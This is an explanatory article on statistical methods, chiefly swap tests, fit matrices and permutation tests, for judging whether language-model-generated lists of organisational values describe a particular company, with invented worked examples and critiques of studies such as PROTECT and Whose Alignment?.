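# Swap tests and identification accuracy for AI-generated lists of organisational values

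## What a swap test asks, and why agreement alone cannot answer it

A swap test checks whether a description of an organisation is specific to that organisation. A researcher has a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) write a list of values for each of several organisations, then swaps the lists among the organisations and compares how well they fit before and after.

Suppose a bank asks a model to list the bank's values, and the model writes "integrity, respect, teamwork, innovation". The bank surveys its employees, and 85% agree that the list describes the bank. Employees of a hospital then see the same list without the bank's name, and 85% of them agree that it describes the hospital. Both groups may be right, since both organisations may value integrity. But the bank's 85% is no longer evidence that the model knew anything about the bank, because a model that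 had never seen the bank's name could have written the same list and got the same result. Agreement is even easier to get because people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate.

### How common the common values are

Companies' published values give a rough idea of how well a blind guess would score. In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) found that 85% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 advertised values on their websites between June and October 2011. Innovation appeared on 80% of the sites, integrity and respect on 70% each, quality on 60% and teamwork on 50%. For a randomly chosen company in the index, the bank's list would therefore score 2.7 hits out of four on average (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.8). The economists explain that advertised values seem to matter so little because "it is easy to claim them, so everybody does".

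However, those percentages are for groups of words. Guiso and colleagues took the 50 most frequent values and merged each with the word that companies most often placed beside it, until nine groups remained. Their "innovation" group also includes excellence, passion, leadership, growth and results. The word "integrity" alone appeared on almost 52% of the sites, compared with 70% for its group.

A newer count with finer categories shows less sameness. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, which covers nearly 700 large companies, puts integrity at 65%, collaboration at 53%, customer focus at 48% and respect at 35%. It counts 62 distinct values, and none of the others passes one third. On these figures the bank's list would score at most 1.9 hits out of four on average. Part of the apparent uniformity therefore comes from using broad categories.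 Anyone who scores a generated list must also choose how broad to make the categories, and broader ones make it easier for any list to fit any company.

Counts from elsewhere also show a few very common values and a long tail of rarer ones. Barter, Fleming and colleagues (2024), in *ASX100 Business Values Review*, examined 102 of Australia's largest listed companies and found that 80% listed at least one of collaboration, integrity and excellence. 80% also listed at least one value outside the thirteen most common. The University of Oxford's *The most prominent UK business values do not include humility or gratitude* covers 221 British companies and reports that collaboration was the most common value, followed by integrity and then excellence. Dominick, Iordanoglou and colleagues (2021), in *Espoused Values of the “Fortune 100 Best Companies to Work For”*, found 24 separate values even among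 62 firms chosen for their lasting place on a list of good employers. The newest comparison, *Faith Belief and the Future of Corporate Culture* (2026), is by the Religious Freedom & Business Foundation, an advocacy body, and ranks innovation first among major companies in the United States, Europe, Southeast Asia and China combined.

A model that lists only the most common values in this distribution will rarely be far wrong, but its lists will carry very little information. There is some reason to expect models to do this. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that alignment training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour to human preferences, makes the values that models express more uniform. That finding is about models' own answers to questions about values, so it does not show that they write generic lists for organisations.

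A common label can still describe a specific value if the organisation defines it in specific terms. MIT Sloan Management Review remarks that the values of McKesson, a pharmaceutical supplier (integrity, customer-first, excellence, respect and accountability), "could apply equally well to an airline ...". It contrasts them with those of Alaska Airlines and McKinsey, which both emphasise customer service. The airline defines this value as "engage with kindness" and the consultancy as using its global network for clients, a difference that a test scoring only the labels would miss.

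### The terms of the test

A *generated value list* is a set of values, usually with short definitions, that a language model writes for an organisation. *Reported values* are what employees say their organisation values in practice, in a survey, a sorting task or a review. They can differ a good deal from the official values on the organisation's website.

A *fit score* measures how well one value list agrees with one organisation's reported values. One way to calculate it uses a common set of, say, twenty value items. Employees rate how strongly their organisation holds each item, and the researcher averages their ratings. The researcher also gives each item a weight based on its place in the generated list, with zero for items the list omits. The fit score is the correlation between the weights and the average ratings. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the two have little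 or no linear relationship.

In a *swap test*, the researcher compares how well each list fits its own organisation with how well it fits another organisation after the lists are swapped. A list that fits most organisations about equally well is a *generic list*.

In *forced-choice identification*, a rater (a person or another model) sees a list and must pick the organisation it belongs to from a fixed set, or sees an organisation and must pick its list. The *chance level* is the accuracy expected from a rater with no relevant information, which is 50% with two equally likely options and 25% with four. An accuracy of 40% is therefore below chance with two options but well above the 10% chance level with ten.

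### Discriminant validity

The bank's survey does not check what psychologists call *discriminant validity*, which a measure has when it agrees more with what it is meant to measure than with what it is not. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, required both this and convergent validity, the agreement between independent measures of the same thing. They noted that "too high correlations" with tests meant to measure something else can invalidate a test.

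Their classic case is a test of social intelligence. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike had correlated its subtests with those of a test of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske rearranged six of his variables and found that three social-intelligence subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with alertness subtests of a different type at 0.29 to 0.40. The agreement among the social subtests, taken alone, would have been modest support for a separate ability called social intelligence, but the comparison with the alertness subtests removed that support.

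The same reasoning applies when organisations replace traits. The model's list is one method of describing an organisation, and the employees' survey is another. A researcher can arrange the fit scores in a *fit matrix*, with a row for each list and a column for each organisation's employees, so that the diagonal holds each list's fit with its own organisation. Campbell and Fiske require each diagonal value to exceed the others in its row and column. They admitted that this might seem too obvious to state, but observed that published measures often failed the requirement, sometimes with fairly large diagonal values.

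Some of the agreement between two measures may come from the methods themselves, which a single fit score cannot reveal. For example, models tend to list flattering words, and employees tend to rate such words highly. This raises every cell of the matrix, including the diagonal. A fit of 0.60 is therefore hard to interpret alone, but how far the diagonal exceeds the other cells is still informative. Campbell and Fiske thought that such evidence of "relative validity" was perhaps all one could hope for in practice.

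They also had a harder requirement, which here means that the bank's list should agree more with the bank's employees than with the list the same model wrote for the hospital. Generic lists are likely to fail this requirement because they resemble each other more than they resemble any particular workplace. The framework is still in use. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, written for its 65th anniversary, proposes newer statistics for it and keeps the conceptual strengths of the original guidelines.

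### Fit, better fit and recognition

A fit score measures how well a generated list fits the organisation's own employees. A swap test measures whether the list fits them better than other organisations' lists do. Forced-choice identification measures whether someone can tell whose list it is. It is easy to mistake one of these results for another. The invented figures below show how they can differ for the bank, with the hospital as the only comparison.

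| The bank's generated list | Its fit with the bank's employees | The hospital list's fit with the bank's employees | Raters who correctly choose the bank over the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity, respect, teamwork, innovation; the hospital's list is almost the same | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Twenty values in order of importance; the hospital has the same twenty in a slightly different order | 0.60 | 0.45 | 52% |
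| Prudence, care with depositors' money, regulatory discipline | 0.05 | 0.10 | 95% |

The four-word list fits well but doesn't distinguish one organisation from another. With the ranked lists, the bank's version fits the bank's employees better, but only because of small differences in order that raters hardly notice. Raters can easily recognise the list about prudence as the bank's, but it is wrong. Perhaps the bank's employees report a workplace that runs on sales targets, while the model described what people expect of a bank.

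The choice of comparison therefore affects the result. Raters who pick the bank over a hospital may be recognising an industry, and their accuracy could fall to chance if the alternative were a second bank. Raters could take the same shortcut with real value statements. MIT Sloan Management Review found that every construction and engineering company in its sample listed integrity as a value, compared with fewer than 20% of the internet companies. That word alone would often be enough to tell a construction company from an internet company in the sample, but not from another construction company.

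Agreement still matters when a list does well in a swap test. If the bank's list had a fit of 0.15 with the bank's employees and the hospital's list had a fit of −0.20 with the same employees, the bank's list would pass the swap test but still describe the bank poorly.

### When the list is to steer or audit an AI system

Developers already steer models with written principles. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes constitutional AI, which trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers against a charter, and says the method is attractive because people can audit and revise the principles. An organisation can do something similar by putting its values into a model's instructions, or by giving them to a second model that grades the answers. In *PROTECT*, Mittal, Nagaralu and Dandapat (2025) used language models to generate values for organisational settings,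 then used the resulting taxonomy to build a dataset for training and evaluating models. The taxonomy has 21 values and is meant for organisations in general.

In a follow-up, *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) gave three small models workplace dilemmas from that dataset and had a larger model judge the answers. With no values in the instructions, the answers already complied with Integrity, Respect and Compliance more than 92% of the time, so naming those values could improve compliance only slightly. Compliance with Innovation, also a very common value, was only 33–39%, though answers judged "unclear or not addressed" also counted as failures. When the researchers named the relevant values in the instructions, the share of dilemmas in which an answer met all of them rose from 60.8% to 67.4% for one model and from 63.9% to 72.1% for another, but fell from 61.6% to 60.5% for the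 third.

So a list of common values can change what a model does. But a hospital using the same list with the same model would get the same change, and neither organisation could tell from a higher compliance score whether the values were its own.

Mittal and colleagues found a related problem inside the models. They tried activation steering, which adds a vector (a long row of numbers) to a model's internal state as it writes. They built a vector for each value by contrasting answers that followed all the relevant values with answers that broke them all. The 21 vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers concluded that the vectors captured a general compliance signal. They attributed this to how they had built the contrasts, since the values themselves differ in meaning. A vector labelled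 "integrity" could therefore mostly represent good behaviour at work, just as a list labelled with a bank's name could fit any employer.

An organisation needs its list of values to help where organisations differ. *COMPASS* (2026) tests this directly for explicit rules, checking models against organisations' own lists of what is allowed and forbidden with 5,920 queries in eight industry scenarios. Values are looser than rules, and a gap in them is easier to miss. Employees at one bank might report that caution comes first and that a senior colleague signs off every exception, while employees at another report that front-line staff settle complaints on the spot. If a customer asks the bank's AI assistant to refund a disputed fee, an immediate refund would suit the second bank but break with the first bank's practice. Yet an auditor who had only the list "integrity, respect, teamwork, innovation"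 could approve an immediate refund or a referral to a senior colleague at either bank.

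## A worked swap test with four invented companies

A swap test can check whether a model's lists distinguish employers as similar as these two banks. The example below works through a full test on four parcel-delivery companies, A, B, C and D. The companies, their employees and all the figures are invented. Because all four companies are in the same business, a list cannot do well merely by describing the industry.

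### From a prompt to a fit score

The researcher starts with twenty value items, such as reliability, thrift and candour, each with a one-line definition. A language model ranks the items by their importance at each company, using a prompt in which only the company's name changes. This gives lists A to D. If the model wrote its lists freely, someone would have to match its wording to the items, and that person's judgement would affect the score. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses a larger common set of 140 statements about values, which both people and language models sort.

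Models do not give the same answer every time, so the researcher runs each prompt several times and averages the positions. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which studied the brands and sources that AI search tools mention, found that even the length of the lists varied from run to run. The prompt also must not contain the answers. If it includes employee reviews, the researcher must survey *held-out employees*, whose answers the model has not seen.

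Next, employees at each company rate every item from 1 to 7 for how much it counts in daily practice. The lower-case letters a to d stand for the four workforces. Ratings of values may bunch near the top of the scale. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* notes that people tend to rate most values as somewhat to very important, and instead had its participants pick the most and least important value from sets of five. Ratings are adequate here because the swap test uses only the averages for each workforce, and *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey* reports that, in research on values, rating and ranking give similar results in the aggregate.

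The researcher turns the average ratings into ranks and compares them with the list's order by Spearman's rank correlation. For each item, take the difference *d* between its two ranks and square it. With *n* items, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Five items are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Value | Place in list B | Rank among employees b | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
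| Reliability | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Thrift | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Teamwork | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Candour | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Speed | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 6, and *n*(*n*² − 1) is 120, so the fit score is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Employees at company c rank the same five values in the order reliability, teamwork, speed, candour, thrift. The squares add up to 14 when list B is compared with their ranking, so its score is 0.30. With all twenty items, the squares for list B and its own employees add up to 638, which gives a fit of 0.52.

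### The fit matrix and the own-list advantage

The researcher does this for every list with every workforce, which gives the following fit matrix, with the diagonal in bold.

| | Employees a | Employees b | Employees c | Employees d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | **0.62** | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| List B | 0.45 | **0.52** | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| List C | 0.30 | 0.28 | **0.41** | 0.27 |
| List D | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 | **0.47** |

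The four diagonal cells add up to 2.02, so their mean is 0.505. The other twelve add up to 4.93, a mean of about 0.411. The difference, about 0.094, is the *own-list advantage*, which is how much better the lists fit their own companies than the others, on average. The average fit with the wrong companies is about 81% of the average fit with the right ones.

Brain researchers use the same measure. Amico and Goñi (2018), in *The quest for identifiability in human functional connectomes*, compared two brain scans from each of 100 people. They correlated everyone's first scan with everyone's second, subtracted the mean of the other cells from the mean of the diagonal, and multiplied by 100. On their scale, the four companies would score 9.4. Earlier work had only counted how often a person's two scans were the best match, and Amico and Goñi wanted a measure that also showed by how much. *Competitive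 interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation* later used the measure to check whether a simulation of brain activity built for one person fits that person's scan better than other people's. This is very close to a swap test, since one side of the matrix comes from a model.

The lists vary widely around the average. List A has the best fit with its own employees, 0.62, but it fits the other three workforces almost as well, so its advantage is only 0.043. List C has the worst fit with its own employees, 0.41, and the largest advantage, 0.127. A researcher who had only the diagonal would conclude that the model described company A best and company C worst.

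Published fit scores often come without the rest of the matrix. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model inferred people's values from their casual conversations with it, and the results had a respectable correlation of about 0.58 with the people's own survey answers. In the worked example, list A also scores 0.58 with the employees of company b, even though it wasn't written for them.

Swaps with real language models show that the result depends heavily on what is swapped in. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave a model records of a user's past behaviour to help it tag films or write headlines, among other tasks, as that user would. The user's own records raised the log-probability that the model gave to the correct answer by 0.041 per token (a word or part of a word). Other users' records on similar content raised it by 0.024, more than half as much, while another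 user's whole profile raised it by only 0.005, about an eighth as much.

The own-list advantage also takes no account of how much the fit scores vary, as *The individuality of shape asymmetries of the human cerebral cortex* points out. It corrects for this by dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the off-diagonal cells, which gives 0.094/0.115, or about 0.8, for the four companies. In this example, however, most of that variation comes from how well the lists fit companies in general, so one very generic list lowers the standardised figure without changing the own-list advantage.

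### Reading by rows and by columns

The researcher can also count correct matches, but the count depends on the direction of matching. Reading along the rows to find the workforce each list fits best gives 4 of 4 correct, because list A fits employees a best, list B fits employees b best, and so on. Reading down the columns to find the list that fits each workforce best gives 1 of 4 correct, because list A fits every workforce best. Even employees b score 0.58 with list A and only 0.52 with their own list.

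This problem also occurs in computer search. *Fast Search with Poor OCR* (2019), a paper on searching badly scanned text, explains that if A is the nearest neighbour of B, B need not be the nearest neighbour of A. Some items, known as hubs, are the nearest neighbours of many others and cause false matches. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) traces this to items near the centre of the data, which appear close to everything else. A generic list resembles the average company, so it also appears close to all the others.

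When list A is the best fit for every workforce, exactly one match is correct, whichever company list A belongs to. The result would have been 1 of 4 whether the lists were shuffled or were perfect descriptions apart from list A's wide appeal. It therefore doesn't show whether the lists are specific, or whether they are better than chance.

The row-wise count has a similar weakness. Suppose employees a agree more readily with any list, which adds 0.20 to every score in their column. The column becomes 0.82, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.58. Every list now fits employees a best, so the row-wise count drops from 4 to 1, although the lists have not changed. Checking both directions is therefore worthwhile, as *Mapping brain–behavior networks using functional and structural connectome fingerprinting* did by matching the first day's scans to the second day's and then the reverse.

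Another solution is to match all the lists at once, each to a different workforce, and choose the matching with the highest total fit. *Large-scale comparative analysis reveals top graph signal processing features for subject identification* matched brain scans this way with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems. In this example, matching all the lists at once identifies all four companies correctly, with or without the extra 0.20.

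Still, the column-wise answer is the useful one for a company that just wants the best available description. Company c would do better with list A (0.55) than with its own list (0.41).

### The permutation test

With only four companies, the lists might fit their own employees best by luck. A *permutation test* measures how surprising the result is by comparing it with the results from every other way of assigning the lists to the companies.

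The null hypothesis is that the lists have nothing to do with the particular companies. If so, the true assignment is no more likely to do well than any other. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign four lists to four companies. Let F(i, j) be the fit of list i with workforce j, and let p(i) be the workforce that assignment p gives to list i. The test statistic is

T(p) = F(A, p(A)) + F(B, p(B)) + F(C, p(C)) + F(D, p(D)).

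The researcher computes it for all 24 assignments:

| Workforces assigned to lists A, B, C, D | T(p) |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (the true assignment) | 2.02 |
| b, a, c, d | 1.91 |
| d, b, c, a | 1.91 |
| c, b, a, d | 1.84 |
| 19 other assignments | 1.63 to 1.82 |
| c, a, d, b | 1.62 |

The p-value is the share of assignments whose sum is at least as large as the true one. Only the true assignment reaches 2.02, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove that this procedure is valid for any statistic the researcher fixes in advance, meaning that a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time if the null hypothesis is true. They also point out that the count always includes the true assignment, so the p-value can never be below one divided by the number of assignments. The smallest possible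 p-value is therefore 1/24 with four companies and 1/6 with three.

Testing the own-list advantage instead of the sum would give the same result. The sixteen cells add up to 6.95 under every assignment, so a larger sum for the matched cells always leaves less for the others. With four companies, the advantage is T/3 − 0.579. Its average over all 24 assignments is exactly zero, so zero is the natural benchmark for lists that contain no information about the companies.

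Two quicker calculations would each give a p-value of about 0.004, roughly a tenth of the correct value, 1/24. *Brain Functional Connectivity and Anatomical Features as Predictors of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* matched young people's brain scans over time, let the same scan be the best match for several people, and took its p-value from the binomial distribution. For the four companies, that would mean four independent guesses, each with a 1 in 4 chance of being right, and a p-value of 1/256. But the four lists' best matches are four different workforces, and a random assignment agrees with all four matches 1 time in 24. The other calculation uses a normal approximation. The true sum is 2.7 standard deviations above the average of the 24, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004 in a normal distribution.

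### Why a generic list cannot create a false result

List A distorted the column-wise count, but it can't distort the permutation test, because every assignment uses exactly one cell from each row and one from each column. If list A fitted every workforce 0.10 better, all 24 sums would rise by 0.10. If employees a agreed with everything and raised their column by 0.20, all 24 sums would rise by 0.20. In both cases the true assignment would still lead the next best by 0.11, and the p-value would still be 1/24.

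What matters is therefore how far each cell differs from what its row and column would lead one to expect. To find this, take the cell, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and add back the mean of the whole matrix. For list B and its own employees, this gives 0.52 − 0.4525 − 0.4325 + 0.4344, or about 0.069. *The asymptotic normality of (s, s+1)-cores with distinct parts* (2018), a paper in pure mathematics, makes the same adjustment to study sums of this kind, whose variance depends only on the adjusted cells. The adjusted matrix for the four companies is:

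| | Employees a | Employees b | Employees c | Employees d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | **0.029** | −0.006 | −0.026 | 0.002 |
| List B | −0.006 | **0.069** | −0.041 | −0.023 |
| List C | −0.018 | −0.033 | **0.107** | −0.056 |
| List D | −0.006 | −0.031 | −0.041 | **0.077** |

List A no longer has the highest score in every column, and both directions now give 4 correct matches out of 4. The diagonal adds up to about 0.28, which is the true assignment's lead over the average assignment. List A contributes only a tenth of that lead.

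Psychologists make a similar separation when they study how well people judge strangers. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* warns that a judge can appear accurate just by describing a typical person, so it removes the average profile before measuring accuracy. Language models also have trouble capturing what distinguishes one person from another. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examined how people's survey answers depart from the average answer to each question. Most of the stable differences were specific to particular questions, and only a small part came from a general tendency to answer higher or lower. Models given descriptions of the people recovered about 10% of these question-specific patterns, while the people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. If models have as much trouble with companies, swap tests would normally show high fit scores and a small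 own-list advantage.

The cancellation is exact only if the extra agreement is the same in every cell of the row or column, which may not be true in a real survey. For example, a larger sample at company a would make its average ratings more reliable, which would tend to scale up all the correlations in its column rather than add a constant to them. Company a would then have more influence on the sums. This would not invalidate the p-value, which rests on a different assumption.

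### Exchangeability

That assumption is *exchangeability*. A set of observations is exchangeable if every order is equally likely. Here it means that, under the null hypothesis, the model was as likely to produce these four lists in any other order, for instance with list B written for company D. The workforces can differ in size, mood and how readily they agree, because only one of the two sides needs to be exchangeable (*Hypothesis testing at the extremes*, 2014).

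The researcher uses the same prompt for all four companies so that differences between prompts can't create a match. Suppose the researcher had added an annual report to the prompt for company D because it was the only company large enough to publish one. List D might then stress formal procedures only because annual reports do, and employees at a large company might report formal procedures too. The match would raise the sum even if the model had learned nothing about company D beyond its size.

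Differences between industries cause the same problem on a larger scale. If A and B delivered parcels but C and D ran hospitals, assignments that mixed the industries would have low sums even if the model knew only each company's industry. A small p-value would not show that the model could tell C from D.

The researcher can deal with this by swapping lists only within an industry. *Doubly Robust Kernel Statistics for Testing Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) does something similar in medical-style comparisons of treated and untreated groups, sorting similar cases into bins and shuffling only inside each bin. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) confirms that p-values remain valid under such restrictions. But this leaves only four assignments for the two delivery companies and two hospitals, with sums of 2.02, 1.91, 1.74 and 1.63. The true assignment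 still has the largest sum, but the p-value is now 1/4, the lowest possible with four assignments.

The test also takes the sixteen fit scores as given. If each company surveyed only 60 employees, a different 60 might have produced somewhat different scores, and the p-value does not reflect this. To see how much it matters, the researcher can repeatedly resample the employees who answered, with replacement, and recompute the own-list advantage each time.

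### What other fit scores lose

Spearman's correlation discards information as well. It uses only the order of the employees' average ratings, so a gap of 0.1 between two values counts as much as a gap of 2. It also doesn't depend on how high the ratings are, so employees who rated all twenty values between 2 and 3 out of 7 could still produce a high fit score, even though they think their company hardly practises any of them.

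A simpler score is the overlap between the top values on each side. In the five-item example, list B's top three are reliability, thrift and teamwork. Employees b put reliability, candour and thrift first, and employees c put reliability, teamwork and speed first. Both share two of three values with the list, so their overlap is the same, although Spearman's correlation was 0.70 for b and 0.30 for c. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) explains that this happens because overlap has a sharp cutoff and ignores the order above and below it. Company c's employees put thrift last, but the score treats that like fourth place. Overlap is still practical when the model writes only a few values, or when employees have time to name only three. The same work also discusses Kendall's correlation, which it defines as the share of pairs that both sides put in the same order. It is the easiest of these scores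 to interpret, and it separates the companies, with 8 of 10 pairs for employees b and 6 of 10 for employees c.

*Don't Measure Once* uses rank-biased overlap as a compromise for lists of unequal length. It measures the overlap of the top one, the top two and so on, and gives the early comparisons more weight. List B overlaps equally with both workforces' lists through the top three. In the top four, it shares all four values with employees b and three with employees c, so the two scores would be close. This weighting is reasonable if only the first few values matter. But if nearly every company puts reliability first, the differences between companies lie further down, where the score gives them little weight.

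Employees could also judge the lists directly, by reading each one without the company's name and rating how well it describes their employer. This requires no common set of items, and employees can respond to the definitions as well as the labels. But a direct rating does not show which values made a list fit, and some people rate everything highly. *On being better than average in values* describes a common correction for such habits in value surveys, subtracting each person's average rating, and the objection that this turns absolute importance into relative importance. In a swap test where every employee rates all four lists, the correction leaves the p-value unchanged because it only shifts whole columns. It also can't help with an employee who gives every list the top mark, because that employee has expressed no preference.

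Asking employees to rank the four lists avoids this. *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)* explains that ranking removes the bias towards agreement because nobody can endorse every option. But an employee who thinks all four lists are wrong still has to put one first.

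## PROTECT: a generated value taxonomy checked by asking managers whether they agree

The easiest way to check a generated value list is to ask people whether they agree with it. Mittal and colleagues at Microsoft surveyed managers about PROTECT, their taxonomy of 21 workplace values, and nearly all of them approved. This is reasonable support for a general taxonomy, but similar approval of a list meant to describe a single company would be very little evidence that the list describes that company in particular.

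### From three sources to 21 values

GPT-4, an OpenAI model, generated the values in three ways. First, it turned each of four existing systems into a set of workplace values with definitions. Two of these were the lists of basic human values by the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Milton Rokeach, and the other two were the categories in BeaverTails and SafetyBench, datasets for testing the safety of AI models. Second, GPT-4 wrote a set from the policy settings in Purview, Microsoft's data-governance software. Third, it wrote a set from its own knowledge alone.

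The pooled sets overlapped a lot because the prompts asked for every important value, even if some were similar. The researchers therefore converted each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the most similar groups of definitions. The researchers used two statistics to decide when to stop merging, and both pointed to 21 clusters. GPT-4 gave each cluster a one-word name and a combined definition.

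One of these statistics, the silhouette score, works much like a swap test. It compares how close each definition is to its own cluster with how close it is to the nearest other cluster. So Mittal and colleagues checked whether the values differ from one another, but they had no similar check for organisations. The way they built the taxonomy left no differences between organisations for such a check to detect.

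None of the three sources describes a particular organisation. Schwartz and Rokeach wrote about people in general. The Purview material consists of the settings that any customer can configure, without any company's choices filled in. The prompts that supplied the value systems and the Purview settings also asked for a general taxonomy that "can be applied to any organization". The paper claims that combining the sources captures organisation-specific context, but this can only mean the context of workplaces in general.

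The taxonomy includes integrity, respect, teamwork and innovation, the four words on the invented bank's list. Its definitions are more distinctive than its names. Leadership includes driving "adherence to security protocols", and competence means having the skills to implement and maintain those protocols. These definitions make the taxonomy specific to security compliance, a purpose that a great many companies share.

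The prompts also required names that describe good behaviour in employees who have a lot of the value and bad behaviour in those who have little. Every item is therefore a virtue, so managers have little reason to reject any.

### What the managers endorsed

The survey respondents were managers or leaders responsible for setting their organisations' values and making sure people followed them. Of these, 93% said that all 21 values were important, and the same share said that the list was complete. Slightly fewer (86%) found no redundancy, and 86% rated the grouping into six subgroups as mostly or highly relevant. All respondents were at least "mostly confident" that the taxonomy was accurate.

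The paper's text gives these percentages without the number of respondents. The smallest group that could produce them is 14 people, with 13 agreeing on importance and completeness and 12 finding no redundancy, but groups of 28, 29 and many larger sizes would also fit. If the respondents were a random sample of 14 managers, the 95% confidence interval for the 93% would run from about 66% to almost 100%.

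Even 14,000 such answers would not show that the list suits one organisation better than another, which is a bigger problem than the sample size.

The survey does show that people who work with organisational values found few gaps in the list. This matters for PROTECT because Mittal and colleagues used the 21 values to label thousands of workplace scenarios, and a missing value would have left some scenarios without a suitable label. Respondents also raised useful objections. Some wanted to merge adaptability with flexibility, or to distinguish privacy more clearly from confidentiality. Others suggested adding gratitude or a value for the organisation's vision and purpose, and at least one considered empathy unnecessary.

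Even for a general taxonomy, 93% is hard to interpret without a rival list. The researchers could have shown a second group of managers the taxonomy with five values removed. If 90% of that group had also called the list complete, the original 93% would be very weak evidence that the full list was complete. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. They did not systematically test how substituting individual values would affect people's evaluations or models' predictions.

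The survey lacks nearly everything needed for a swap test of a list that claims to describe one company. The paper's text describes the respondents by role and pools their answers, so it offers no comparison between employers. The respondents also did not rank the values by how much they count in practice. A manager who says that all 21 values are equally important gives no information about their order, and a correlation with that manager's ratings is undefined because the ratings do not vary.

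The respondents were also the people responsible for establishing the official values, so they may not speak for other employees.

None of this is a failure on PROTECT's own terms, since Mittal and colleagues do not claim to describe any particular firm. If a list does make that claim, testing it with their method and finding a similar percentage of managers agreeing would not prove the claim.

### A swap test for a company-specific version

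PROTECT would be a good starting point for a company-specific test because it provides a common set of items. Mittal and colleagues suggest that organisations can weight the 21 values differently, so a model could create company-specific versions by ranking the same values for each of several companies in one industry.

The model would need information that differs between the companies, such as the Purview settings each one has chosen, instead of the blank form. Held-out employees, most of them outside the management team that sets the policies, would rank the values by how much they matter in daily work. The rest of the procedure, from the shared prompt to the permutation test, could be the same as in the test of the four delivery companies.

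The managers' complaints about redundancy would matter more here than they did in the original survey. Suppose the model ranks adaptability 5th and flexibility 12th, while employees who see no difference between the two happen to rank them the other way round. With 21 items, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 9,240, and the two squared differences add up to 98, so the fit score falls by 6 × 98/9,240, or about 0.06, although the reversal reflects no real disagreement. The own-list advantage of the four delivery companies was only about 0.09, so it would be sensible to merge such pairs before the test.

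Under the same formula, a list can get a high fit score even if it was generated for a different company. Suppose the model ranks compliance 1st and innovation 10th for an insurer, and reverses the two for a rival insurer, with the other nineteen values in the same places. If the first insurer's employees agree exactly with their own list, its fit is 1. The rival's list puts the wrong value first, but its fit with the same employees is still 0.89, which a researcher who had only that list would probably consider a very good fit.

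The comparison should also include a generic ranking, such as the average of the lists for all the other companies. If employees' rankings agree with the generic ranking as closely as with their own company's list, the company has gained nothing from having its own list.

### Tests against particular organisations

Mittal and colleagues later used these values to steer three small models in VIAS, where they caution that the taxonomy encodes "one English-language, corporate view of appropriate conduct". In all three models, steering towards one value did not improve that value by more than the average change in the others.

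Two other works from 2026 start from particular organisations' decisions or rules. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, examined whether models weigh evidence as an organisation does. They fitted a regression to the organisation's past decisions to estimate the weight of each piece of information, or cue, in a case. They then fitted the same regression to a model's decisions on the same cases and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights. Decisions are in some ways better evidence than a survey, because they show what an organisation did, not just what its members report.

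One organisation was the European Court of Human Rights, with 1,000 decisions on the right to a fair trial. The other was a German consumer lender, with 1,000 decisions on credit risk. Ten models were given no guidance about the court's practice, and their similarity to the court's weights ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. For the five models tested on the credit decisions, similarity ranged from −0.25 to 0.06.

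Weller and Barkett studied two organisations but ran no swap test, comparing each model's weights only with those of the organisation whose cases it had decided. They could not simply have swapped the weights, because the court's cues include delays and access to counsel, while the lender's include the length of the loan and the applicant's housing. A swap would need two courts or two lenders with the same cues. Without one, the similarity of 0.84 may reflect good general knowledge of what makes a trial unfair, in which case the model would match another court just as well.

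The researchers also put the European court's weights into the prompt. This raised one model's similarity with the court by 0.91, though that model had started with the lowest similarity of the ten. The natural control would be to give the same model a different court's weights. If its similarity with the European court still rose nearly as much, much of the gain would have come from telling the model how courts in general decide such cases.

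The credit results suggest why this control matters. When the models received the lender's weights, they relied more on the state of the applicant's current account and the length and amount of the loan, which almost any lender would consider. But they didn't move towards the lender's reliance on sex and marital status, and four of the five reduced their reliance on whether the applicant was a foreign worker. A modern lender might reject these last two parts of the policy.

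That resistance may be welcome, since the historical decisions may encode discrimination, as Weller and Barkett warn. Weller and Barkett cannot tell whether the models resisted for that reason or have trouble adopting any unfamiliar policy. The models were also only 44–54% accurate on a balanced set of cases before they received any guidance. Weller and Barkett propose a benchmark that pairs documented institutional policies with held-out decisions. Scoring every model's decisions against the other institutions' policies as well would turn the benchmark into a swap test.

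Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, tested explicit rules with a framework called COPAL. They generated 30 fictional companies in 30 industries, with 882 policy rules in total, and gave each model the rules of the company whose chatbot it was to act as. They then wrote 900 customer requests that each involved at least two rules. In one example, a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options, and the chatbot has to describe the products without giving personal medical advice.

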